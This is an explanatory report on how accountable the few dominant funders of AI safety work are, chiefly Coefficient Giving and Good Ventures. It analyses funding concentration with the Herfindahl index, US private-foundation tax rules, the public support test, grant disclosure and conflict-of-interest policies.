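# Accountability when one or two donors fund most AI safety work

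## Who pays for AI safety work, and what it means for a funder to be accountable

AI safety work is the research, policy advice and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by escaping their operators' control. Some of the people who do it work for AI companies or for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of the rest of the work, in nonprofit laboratories, university groups, think tanks and courses for newcomers, depends on philanthropy. Most of that philanthropy comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter who took charge of their giving. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, picks nearly all their grants.

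Donors in AI safety seldom choose the grants themselves, so this report distinguishes them from grantmakers. A *donor* is the person or family who gives the money away. A *grantmaker* is the organisation whose staff choose where the money goes, and it may own none of it. *Funder* refers to both when the difference doesn't matter, and a *grantee* is whoever receives the grant.

### One grant, from the fortune to the laboratory

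Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, designs safety measures meant to work even when an AI system tries to get around them. In 2026 two Coefficient Giving staff members, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, recommended that Redwood receive more than $70 million over two years (Coefficient Giving, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Coefficient had already given Redwood $36 million the previous November (Smith, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

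The money for most such grants comes from the couple's fortune. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal wealth at $11 billion in late 2025, with about $10 billion more already in Good Ventures and further money in other charitable accounts. Good Ventures, which the couple launched in 2011, is a private foundation, meaning a US charity funded by one or a few sources and subject to stricter tax rules than charities with broad public support. It never built a grant staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz instead joined with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create a separate research project. That project became Open Philanthropy in 2014, split from GiveWell in 2017 and took its present name on 18 November 2025.

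According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving because it now wants other rich donors as clients, after working for most of its history mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". That description was accurate enough. Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?* reports that in 2023 the foundation paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and about $4 million on other grants of its own choosing, so Open Philanthropy in effect decided where nearly all of the money went.

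Muehlhauser, one of Coefficient's senior AI grantmakers, describes three kinds of grant in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). Some answer a proposal, some renew an earlier grant with the aim of expanding the grantee, as Redwood's did, and some create a new organisation, in which case staff identify a gap and recruit a founder to fill it. He expected a new hire to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute planned by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman only 12 days after the first conversation.

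Formally, this process produces a recommendation. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says the payment may come from Good Ventures, an affiliated body, or a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity; the donor gives up ownership of the money but can still recommend grants from it. These bodies check legal status and sanctions lists, and have approved over 99% of Coefficient's recommendations. The community foundation asks some grantees for written reports. Coefficient advises those grantees to spend as little time as possible on them, because its own staff typically never see the reports and the foundation makes grants in this area only on Coefficient's advice. Coefficient's programme officers mostly follow a grant through phone calls and direct requests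 for information.

The public sees less of the grant than any of these parties. By default, Coefficient posts a short note on each grant's purpose and rationale. But according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders from a platform that itself channels donations, Coefficient's public database on 1 November 2026 still lacked the new Redwood grant and its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Coefficient had announced both grants in posts, so they were not concealed, but a reader who relied on the database alone would have missed about $230 million in funding.

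### An actor, a forum and a consequence

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Much later writing on the subject has adopted this definition.

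Bovens's definition of accountability is narrower than everyday usage. Publishing information makes an actor transparent, but the actor is accountable only if a particular forum takes up that information and can act on it. The actor must also be obliged to explain its conduct; a funder that answers critics out of courtesy can stop at any time. Consequences need only be possible, so a forum that never punishes anyone may still hold an actor to account if everyone knows that it could. Accountability also concerns past conduct that the actor must defend, which separates it from rules that forbid a decision in advance.

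A public agency is clearly accountable, because several parties can each demand an explanation from it and act if the explanation is poor. The US National Science Foundation, together with the defence research agency DARPA, runs a programme called AI Forge that pays universities for work on the interpretability and control of AI systems, with awards of about $1.5 million. If the Foundation spends badly, Congress can call its director to testify and cut its budget the following year. An inspector general audits its grants. A rejected applicant receives the reviewers' comments and may ask for reconsideration. These forums may not judge science well, and a congressional committee may punish a good grant because its title sounds silly.

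Coefficient's staff also answer to a demanding forum. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the company that employs the grant investigators has a board of four: Tuna (the chair), Moskovitz, chief executive Alexander Berger, and GiveWell co-founder Elie Hassenfeld. Forbes India reports that Berger and Tuna also take a weekly walk to discuss strategy and the pace of giving. As of 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Tuna and Moskovitz also covered the organisation's operating costs. The donors can therefore question a grant, judge it and impose consequences, up to ending a whole line of funding, as Good Ventures did with several causes in 2024.

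That makes the grantmaker accountable to the donors, but it does not make the donors accountable, because nobody on that board has authority over them. Hassenfeld comes closest to being an outsider, but GiveWell has accepted operating money from Coefficient and Good Ventures, which it caps at 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017, last updated December 2025). The community foundation and the trust that pay the grants can refuse an unlawful grant, but a foolish one passes if it is lawful.

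Grantees can object, and Coefficient invites criticism. It also takes complaints about ethical or professional misconduct through EthicsPoint, an independent organisation that forwards them to uninvolved Coefficient staff. The complaint still ends up with the organisation it concerns, and the person making it may need a grant renewal next year. The channel does not cover the more ordinary grievance that Coefficient backed the wrong research.

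The last group to consider is the interested public, whose relationship with Coefficient falls short of Bovens's test, as one exchange shows. Muehlhauser had written, on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that a shortage of grantmakers left millions of dollars idle. A commenter named Scott, who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, listed five organisations that in his view could each absorb an extra $10 million, and asked why they still needed money. Muehlhauser replied that some grantees wanted to diversify their funders, some could use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar, some had only recently found a use for more money, and some were waiting in a queue. He declined to discuss particular groups, and noted that Coefficient sometimes holds private information that makes it pessimistic about an organisation. The reply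 was courteous and informative, but Muehlhauser did not owe it, Scott could not check the private information, and no consequence would have followed if the reasons had been bad.

A rival funder may partly serve as a forum that holds Coefficient Giving to account. A laboratory that Coefficient turns down can apply to the rival, and if the rival funds it and the work succeeds, Coefficient's judgement looks worse. Coefficient's staff recognise the value of other funders. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes the organisation and Good Ventures as a concentrated share of the field's philanthropy and invites others to correct its blind spots. Their ability to do so depends on how much money they have.

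### The other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which several evaluators state how much they would value giving each applicant more money, and a procedure called the S-process combines their valuations into one allocation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the rounds' only funder until 2026. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors and also runs private funds for them. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, has a programme on "AI resilience" but had published no list of its grants by November 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, funds work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays for academic research. The AI Safety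 Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), run by former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang, pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps. Manifund gives individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets to fund projects publicly. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, largely to individuals and new projects, from 2017 until August 2026, when it closed and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

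Four newer funders have either no figure for 2025 or a negligible one. The Astralis Foundation pools donors' money for work in Europe and Asia. Lightcone Commons runs funding rounds modelled on SFF's. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now makes small grants, and the GTR AI Safety Fund distributes money from the German investor Jan Beckers.

Manifund's edition of 1 November 2026 gives dollar estimates for each of them. The shares below are calculated from those estimates.

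| Grantmaker | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
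| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Economists often summarize such a table with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. A field with one funder scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a field with ten equal funders scores 1,000. Squaring gives large shares far more weight than small ones. In 2025, Coefficient's 72.2% contributes about 5,220 points and the other seven funders together about 190, for a total near 5,400. On the 2026 estimates, the index is about 3,300. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score, which is 1.9 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.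 In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The comparison is loose, since funders do not sell anything and merger authorities worry about prices.

If Coefficient had left in 2025, every other funder would have had to give 3.6 times what it gave to keep total giving level. In 2026 the multiple would be about 2.2. A *dominant funder* is one whose money most grantees in a field could not replace from other sources if it withdrew. Coefficient easily met that description in 2025 and probably still does, though by a smaller margin.

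### How far to trust the shares

The fall from 72% to 54% rests on forecasts, several of them uncertain. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring material that the organisation has since taken down. The July copy of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had estimated about $350 million by doubling half a year's growth in the total on Longview's website. Macroscopic's "up to $100 million" also covers causes other than AI. The OpenAI Foundation estimate starts from $130 million that the Foundation was working to finalise in June. Without the Foundation, Coefficient's 2026 share would rise to 62% and the index to about 4,200.

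Coefficient's own number is also uncertain and could be too high or too low. In March 2026 Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not grow dramatically that year. By September it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. At the latest count, the public database showed only about $287 million for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund counts. Coefficient adds grants late and sometimes changes their dates, so much of the gap may close, but outsiders cannot yet verify the $1 billion.

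Even for 2025 alone, Coefficient's AI giving has several correct totals, and quoting one without its scope can easily mislead. Its letter reports $157 million for the technical AI safety team, across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. Its September post reports $351 million for the wider group of technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million. The $409 million in the table combines $324 million from the public list of its AI fund with $85 million from a second fund that covers catastrophic risks more generally. Coefficient's share of the 2025 total drops to 69% using the $351 million, or 67% using the $324 million alone, which barely changes the conclusion.

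Double counting matters even less. Coefficient funds BlueDot, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, so some money is counted twice. Manifund judges that this does not substantially change the totals, and the sums it itemises support that judgment, since AISTOF put $1.75 million through the platform in 2025.

The table's omissions are larger. It leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend. It also leaves out some smaller or less regular donors, including the Future of Life Institute, with $7 million in grants for 2025, and Nvidia, which in October 2026 pledged computing capacity worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Astralis has no 2025 figure, although it gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Donors who give directly, with or without advice, may not appear anywhere.

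Much of the disagreement between published estimates of Coefficient's share comes from these choices. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, a wiki page and a weak source, puts Coefficient at about 60% of "external" funding, a figure it attaches to $336 million of grants since 2014, and also at about 55% of yearly AI safety funding. The second figure rests on $65 million a year, which implies a field of only about $118 million, roughly a fifth of the total in the table. Counting in-house and public spending gives the shares of 30 to 40% that also circulate. With Coefficient at $409 million and the 2025 total at $566 million, one would have to add between $460 million and $800 million of such spending to bring its share into that range.

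The right denominator depends on who is asking. Someone who wants to know how much the world spends on making AI safe should include the companies' spending. But an independent researcher who hopes to examine those companies can't turn to their internal budgets as an alternative to Coefficient, or to a government programme open only to universities in another country. The philanthropic total is closer to the pool that researcher can apply to, though it still overstates the options, because Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and AISTOF find most of their grants themselves or run no open application.

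### Counting by the original donor

A table of grantmakers shows who decides how the money is spent. Tracing the money to its original donors gives a different result, because Coefficient no longer spends only Good Ventures' money. Coefficient Giving reports that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, and that over $200 million of this came from other donors, more than double the amount from other donors in 2024. If other donors also supplied about a fifth of its AI grants, Tuna and Moskovitz would have supplied about $327 million of the 2025 total, or 58%.

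The couple's real share was probably closer to 72%. The rebranding announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025), singles out multi-donor funds for reducing lead poisoning and for economic growth, which have over $240 million in commitments between them. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving says it typically advises individual donors instead, more than 20 of them, who then give under their own names. It does this partly because a policy group gains credibility from a funder who visibly shares its politics or its country. These gifts lower the couple's share of the field, but Coefficient's influence is larger than its line in the table suggests, because its staff found and vetted the grants.

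For 2026 the two counts are similar at the top. The $1 billion in the table comes from Muehlhauser, who was describing only Good Ventures' AI grants and expected dozens of other donors to add more on Coefficient's advice. Moskovitz has also begun to fund grants that other grantmakers choose. He joined Tallinn as a donor in SFF's main 2026 round and, by Manifund's account, is funding $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. Lightcone Commons tentatively listed him for about $5 million of its first round. If those sums are counted as his, the couple supply about 56% of expected giving, and the index rises to about 3,500 with each pooled fund treated as one source. If Longview's and Astralis's pools are instead split into many small donors, the index is a little above 3,300.

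The headline number barely changes, but the second tier does. SFF looks like an independent funder of $64 million, but nearly half of that is now Moskovitz's money. The evaluators who allocate it are not Coefficient's, so they can back a project that Coefficient's staff rejected, but they cannot protect a grantee if Moskovitz's fortunes or wishes change. Funding may become less concentrated if the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI bring in new donors, but as of July 2026 the bulletin's compiler saw little sign that donors had recently entered the field. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in it for years.

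Many grantees already try to manage this risk. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, so each dollar from another donor can in effect let them accept one more from the foundation. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, seems to have had some success in diversifying its funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), which describes commitments FAR.AI won in 2025, names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters. In 2025, the money from these three funders came mostly from three different fortunes. A laboratory that adds money from SFF's 2026 round to a Coefficient grant to keep Good Ventures' share below half may be adding more of Moskovitz's money.

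## Which legal and institutional checks apply to a private funder

Rival funders are one possible check on a dominant funder, and political scientists have catalogued others. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) asked who can hold the World Bank, a multinational company or a powerful state to account, and listed seven mechanisms that work without a global electorate. The list applies fairly well to an AI safety funder, which has no electorate either, although Grant and Keohane mainly had governments and international bodies in mind.

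Their definition of accountability is close to Bovens's, but it adds that both sides must broadly accept the standards and the judges as legitimate. That condition is hard to meet in AI safety funding, because researchers disagree about what makes a good bet.

Grant and Keohane's seven accountability mechanisms differ in who is entitled to judge the powerful. In the delegation model, those who gave them their power have that right, and hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability mostly work this way. In the participation model, the people affected by their decisions have it, and they act through markets, peers and public reputation. Coefficient Giving's power fits the delegation model because donors gave it the job, but the donors' own power does not, because nobody delegated Moskovitz's fortune to him. The question here is which of the seven mechanisms could penalize a dominant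 funder for a bad decision, which is separate from whether such power is legitimate in a democracy.

### Superiors, boards and budgets

Hierarchical accountability is a boss's power to remove a subordinate, narrow their job or cut their pay. It works inside Coefficient Giving as it does in any company. A programme officer who keeps recommending poor grants can lose their post, and so can the chief executive. But it doesn't apply to Tuna and Moskovitz, because they have no superior.

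In supervisory accountability, one organisation oversees another, as member states oversee the World Bank through its executive board. The obvious supervisor for Coefficient is Good Ventures, whose money it mostly directs. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* lists the foundation's board as Tuna, who chairs it, Moskovitz, who is secretary and treasurer, and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. The couple can outvote Makan. Tuna also chairs the board of Coefficient's nonprofit research arm, whose other members are Moskovitz, Berger and Rakesh Mehta, according to Coefficient Giving. In late 2025 Makan held the fourth seat on that board, according to Open Philanthropy. Tuna chairs the board that oversees the grant investigators as well, and Moskovitz sits on it. These boards can correct Coefficient's staff, but none has a majority of outsiders who could overrule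 the donors.

The charities that host donor-advised funds are independent of the couple and must approve each grant they pay. Grant and Keohane would class that approval with checks and balances, because it comes before a decision takes effect. In practice, it rarely constrains Coefficient.

Fiscal accountability, the power of funders to demand reports and cut budgets, is the strongest form of accountability in AI safety. Donors can use it on Coefficient, and Coefficient can use it on its grantees. Grant and Keohane found the same pattern among nongovernmental organisations, few of which had clear procedures for answering to anyone except their members and financial contributors. Nobody funds Moskovitz, so nobody can hold him to account this way. Grant and Keohane also observed that self-financing autocracies that depend little on the rest of the world are very hard to hold to account. A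 donor with a private fortune lacks a state's military power but has the same financial independence.

Coefficient's outside donors are a partial exception, since they can take their money elsewhere if its advice disappoints them. Losing them would hurt Coefficient but would not change what Tuna and Moskovitz do with their own money.

### What foundation law punishes

Courts and tax authorities can act against the donors themselves. But Grant and Keohane note that courts usually ask only whether people in power obeyed the law. US law on private foundations fits this description closely.

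The IRS's *Private foundation excise taxes* describes five kinds of misconduct that trigger a penalty tax: self-dealing, failure to distribute enough money each year, certain business holdings, investments that endanger the charitable purpose, and certain forbidden expenditures. The foundation may owe the tax, as may its managers or main contributors in some cases. The first round of tax applies automatically, but except in cases of self-dealing, the IRS can set it aside if the foundation had reasonable cause and corrects the problem in time.

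Self-dealing means a transaction between a foundation and a "disqualified person", which includes large contributors, managers and their close relatives. Tuna and Moskovitz are both disqualified persons. Exponent Philanthropy's *Six Excise Taxes Every Private Foundation Needs to Know* gives an example of self-dealing that favors the foundation, renting space from a trustee at below-market rates. The U.S. Code charges the insider an initial tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year the deal stands, and a further tax of 200% may follow if the insider doesn't undo it. If Good Ventures bought a painting from Moskovitz for $1 million, he would owe $100,000 for each year or part of a year until he reversed the sale, and $2 million more if he refused.

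The distribution rule requires a foundation to spend at least 5% of its endowment's market value on charitable purposes each year, according to Exponent Philanthropy's summary. Under the rules described in the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation may set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects and may carry spending above the minimum forward for five years.

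Good Ventures' tax returns show how loosely the 5% minimum payout rule constrains it. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page based on tax filings, reports charitable disbursements of $377 million in the year to June 2024, about 6.4% of the $5.86 billion in assets the foundation held at the start of that year. In the year to June 2018 it paid out only $39 million, against a minimum of roughly $51 million, but it had exceeded the previous year's minimum by about $40 million, more than enough to cover the gap. These are rough checks, since the assets on a return are not exactly the base that the rule uses. By June 2024 the assets had reached $7.94 billion, which implies a minimum of about $400 million a year across all causes. Good Ventures had already reported grants of well over that sum for 2023.

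A private foundation may not spend money on lobbying, campaigning for candidates or non-charitable purposes. *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*, an IRS guide archived in 2009, put the initial tax on such spending at 20% of the amount for the foundation and 5% for a manager who knowingly agreed to it.

A foundation can obey all these rules and still fund bad research. Suppose Good Ventures gave $50 million to a laboratory whose method most specialists considered hopeless, and the laboratory produced nothing of use. If the laboratory were a genuine charity with no ties to the couple, the grant would still be lawful and would count in full towards the 5% minimum. No official would ask why the foundation chose that laboratory. This is partly because legislators cannot define a foolish research grant in a statute the way they can define self-dealing, and few researchers would want tax officials to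 try. The rules exist to stop people from taking a tax deduction and then hoarding the money or using it for themselves, and they do that fairly well.

The public annual return, Form 990-PF, serves the same purpose. It lists the foundation's assets, income, officers and grants. It shows that Tuna and Moskovitz take no pay from Good Ventures, but not which applicants the foundation turned down or why.

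### What each legal form must disclose

Donors who dislike these rules can give in other ways, and most large donors use several. The couple gives through five legal forms, which leave different public records.

| Legal form | Where the couple or Coefficient use it | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Good Ventures Foundation | A yearly return with assets, officers and grants |
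| Donor-advised fund | An account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, among others | The host charity's return, which lists its grants but not the account behind each |
| Limited liability company (LLC) | Good Ventures LLC, Coefficient Giving LLC | No yearly public return |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Coefficient Giving Action Fund | A yearly return with grants, but not donors' names |
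| Public charity | Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc | A yearly return with grants and the level of public support, but not donors' names |

An LLC is an ordinary private company. Good Ventures LLC makes investments and donates its net earnings to the foundation, and Coefficient Giving LLC employs the staff who investigate grants. Neither activity requires a company to publish its budget or payments. A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby much more freely than a charity, which makes it useful to a funder who wants to influence AI legislation.

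According to Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication, Steve and Connie Ballmer and MacKenzie Scott publish good grant databases, but because they give through LLCs and donor-advised funds, readers can't know whether the databases are complete and learn nothing about the budgets of the operations behind them.

The same difficulty affects anyone trying to reconcile the couple's numbers. Good Ventures reported $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation for 2023, but the foundation's tax returns show disbursements of $338 million for the year to June 2023 and $377 million for the following year. Heavy spending around the middle of 2023 could explain the gap. More likely, Good Ventures uses one website for the foundation, the LLC and the donor-advised fund, so its total includes grants that never passed through the foundation's accounts. The foundation's returns can't settle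 the matter, because grants from the donor-advised fund appear in the community foundation's filing, mixed with those of its many other donors.

### A test of the grantee's independence

One tax rule applies to the grantee rather than the funder: a charity that depends too much on a single source of funding becomes a private foundation, subject to all the restrictions that status brings.

Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), a charity must get at least a third of its total support over a five-year period from the public, government or other public charities to qualify as a public charity. Each private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total. Spouses count as one donor, so personal gifts from Tuna and Moskovitz would share a single 2% allowance. A charity that falls short of a third can still qualify with 10% if it persuades the IRS that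 it is publicly supported in substance. New charities don't have to pass the test during their first five years. An established charity that passed last year keeps its status this year even if its percentage has since dropped.

For example, a laboratory in its sixth year might have received $10 million over the past five years, with $7 million from one foundation and $300,000 from each of ten unrelated donors. The cap on each donor is 2% of the total, so the foundation and the ten donors each count for only $200,000. Public support is therefore $2.2 million, or 22%, and the laboratory fails the one-third test.

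If the foundation instead gives its $7 million to a publicly supported charity, which then grants it to the laboratory, the full amount counts as public support. The 2% cap does not apply to grants from such charities.

| Source | Received | Counted if the foundation pays directly | Counted if a public charity pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large grant | $7.0 million | $0.2 million | $7.0 million |
| Ten other donors | $3.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
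| Total | $10.0 million | $2.2 million (22%) | $9.0 million (90%) |

Coefficient's staff can recommend that Good Ventures pay a grant directly or that a donor-advised fund at a community foundation pay it, and the choice may decide whether a grantee passes the public support test. Either way, the laboratory would lose 70% of its income if one donor changed course, and the same people may have chosen the grant.

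Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), a guide from a pro bono law firm in Los Angeles, says that grants from public charities are generally exempt from the cap on how much of each donor's giving counts as public support. Under the Treasury regulation behind the test, money that a donor has earmarked for a particular charity remains subject to that donor's cap, even if another charity passes it on. Hosts of donor-advised funds can argue that donors only recommend grants and that the host makes the decision. Tax lawyers would have to judge how well that argument holds up when a host almost never refuses.

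A laboratory that stays at 22% public support has to use the 10% route. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* discusses a similar charity, with 15% public support, and tells it to explain on its return the facts that show it is publicly supported. Relevant facts include a continuous effort to raise money from the public, a board that represents broad public interests, and services open to the public. A research nonprofit with one major funder, a board of specialists and no public fundraising might struggle to make that case. A charity may also leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation if it is large, unexpected and from a disinterested donor, but a renewal from the field's main funder is hardly unexpected. Leaving it out wouldn't help in this example anyway, because total support would fall to $3 million and the cap per donor to $60,000, so the ten donors would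 count for $600,000, or 20%.

Spreading out the smaller gifts helps a little. If the remaining $3 million came from thirty donors who gave $100,000 each, all of it would count, and public support would rise to 32%, still just below a third. In general, when every donor but the largest stays under 2%, public support equals 2% plus the share the largest donor did not provide. A single foundation can therefore supply up to about 69% of a charity's income before the charity fails the one-third test, and up to 92% before the charity also loses the 10% route. The rule gives grantees a legal reason to look for other donors, on top of the wish for independence that many already have, but it allows far more dependence than most of them would choose.

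The test also leaves a partial public record. A charity's return shows what percentage of its support comes from the public, but the IRS warns charities not to file their lists of large donors, because the public may inspect the return. A reader can learn that a laboratory gets only 22% of its support from the public, but not who provides the rest, unless a private foundation provided it and listed the grant on its own return.

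### Customers and peers

Market accountability, as Grant and Keohane use the term, is accountability to investors and consumers, who can withhold capital or stop buying. A foundation has no investors or consumers. Coefficient has something like customers now that it advises other donors, and a donor who loses confidence in it can hire Longview instead. Grantees could in theory refuse Coefficient's money, but refusal would hurt most of them far more than it would hurt Coefficient. The strongest laboratories have some bargaining power, which they already use when they limit the share of their budget that can come from one source.

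Under peer accountability, organisations of the same kind judge one another, and those rated poorly find it harder to get cooperation. This gives other funders modest influence over Coefficient, because a laboratory that limits Good Ventures' share of its funding can accept more from Good Ventures only if others also give more. That influence is weaker when the other funder is also spending Moskovitz's money, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund partly was in 2026.

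Peer judgement works best on questions that someone can check. Grant and Keohane describe a 1995 dispute in which Greenpeace opposed Shell's plan to sink an oil platform called the Brent Spar. Greenpeace claimed that the platform held 5,000 tons of oil, far more than Shell's estimate. An independent marine certification body was able to measure the oil and broadly confirmed Shell's figure, and Greenpeace had to admit its error. It may take years before anyone can check whether a funder was right to back one approach to AI alignment over another, and Coefficient need not hire anyone to do so.

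### Reputation and voluntary disclosure

Public reputation is the remaining check. Critics can embarrass a funder, which can then lose prestige and self-esteem, and a grantmaker courting new donors can also lose potential donors. Grant and Keohane think this mechanism relies almost entirely on transparency, so its strength depends first on what Coefficient tells the public, and Coefficient discloses most of that by choice.

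Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, used to aim for more openness. In *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, it complained that philanthropists make key decisions behind closed doors, and that "it's difficult for outsiders to learn from and critique philanthropists' work". It wanted them to document their reasoning, results and mistakes. *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* describes a more limited policy. Staff had stopped writing in detail about every grant because doing so had become more burdensome, and they thought that explaining their general thinking and a selection of representative grants would bring similar benefits. Readers can still learn a good deal about Coefficient's strategy this way, but the grants it selects for detailed accounts are probably not the ones a critic would choose.

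Some grants are never published. An earlier policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, promised to publish "almost all" grants and gave safety concerns as one reason for leaving some out. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* now promises the "vast majority". It makes exceptions in rare cases where publicity could endanger a grantee, invade someone's privacy or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Grants usually appear within a few months, though Coefficient may wait for the grantee's own announcement or group similar grants together.

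These are reasonable grounds for secrecy. A group that works on AI policy under a hostile government could suffer if its American funding became known. But outsiders can infer little about the amount of money disclosed from a promise about the number of grants. If Coefficient published 19 of every 20 grants, the missing one could still be the largest. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a grant is missing because publication would be dangerous or because the entry is late.

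Readers must rely on Coefficient's word most for conflicts of interest. Many of its staff have friends, partners or former colleagues at the organisations they fund, which is hard to avoid in a small field. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires each grant investigator to list these relationships and any relevant financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and recommends a remedy, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. Staff must also disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they could not politely decline, and may not trade shares on a restricted list. Coefficient discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

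As a staff policy, this is fairly thorough. The public summary applies to "team members" and does not mention the donors or the board, although the couple's own investments in AI companies could create a larger conflict than any investigator's friendship. Outsiders also can't check how well the policy works. Open Philanthropy used to publish its investigators' relationships with grantees. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, partly because some seemed to intrude on the privacy of staff and grantees. A rejected applicant who suspects that a competitor won through a friendship can complain, but can't look up whether the investigator declared the friendship.

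## What a funder gains from freedom from outside control

Few outsiders can penalise Tuna and Moskovitz for a bad grant, and defenders of private giving see that as part of its value. A funder that doesn't have to satisfy voters, shareholders or a review panel can decide quickly, wait decades for results and back ideas that most experts doubt. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, defended this approach in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving".

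### Quick decisions and long waits

Speed is the easiest advantage to document. Besides the 12-day approval for Tsimerman's institute, *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's updated version of Karnofsky's essay, mentions a grant that took three days from proposal to approval. In 2025 the technical AI safety team changed its approval process for one large call for proposals to speed it up, and other teams were considering similar changes.

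Most of this speed comes from letting a few people decide. A funder could approve a grant in three days and still defend it before an outside board a year later. Speed is therefore a good argument against making funders get approval before each grant, but it has little bearing on whether anyone should judge their grants afterwards.

There is better evidence for the argument that independent funders can take a long view. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT launched, when very few philanthropists took the risks of rapid AI progress seriously. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the annual letter that most of the money went to training people and to young research centres with wide latitude to explore, because the field was so small. The funding felt highly speculative, and the field lacked talent and a clear strategy.

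Berger's main example is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme that began as a side project by some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. They thought a summer programme could prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety, and Coefficient gave the project $250,000 in 2019. The programme started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

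Coefficient chose this example with hindsight, and MATS supplied the 80% figure. Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. The programme's growth is easy to confirm, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened without the grant. A programme that admits about one applicant in twenty will mostly pick talented people who already want to work on AI safety, and some of them would have found another way in. The updated essay describes several disappointments, including malaria research that has not yet saved lives and pandemic legislation that Congress mostly did not fund, but none of them is an AI safety grant. Elsewhere, Coefficient has acknowledged one error in AI safety, its slow start on technical research.

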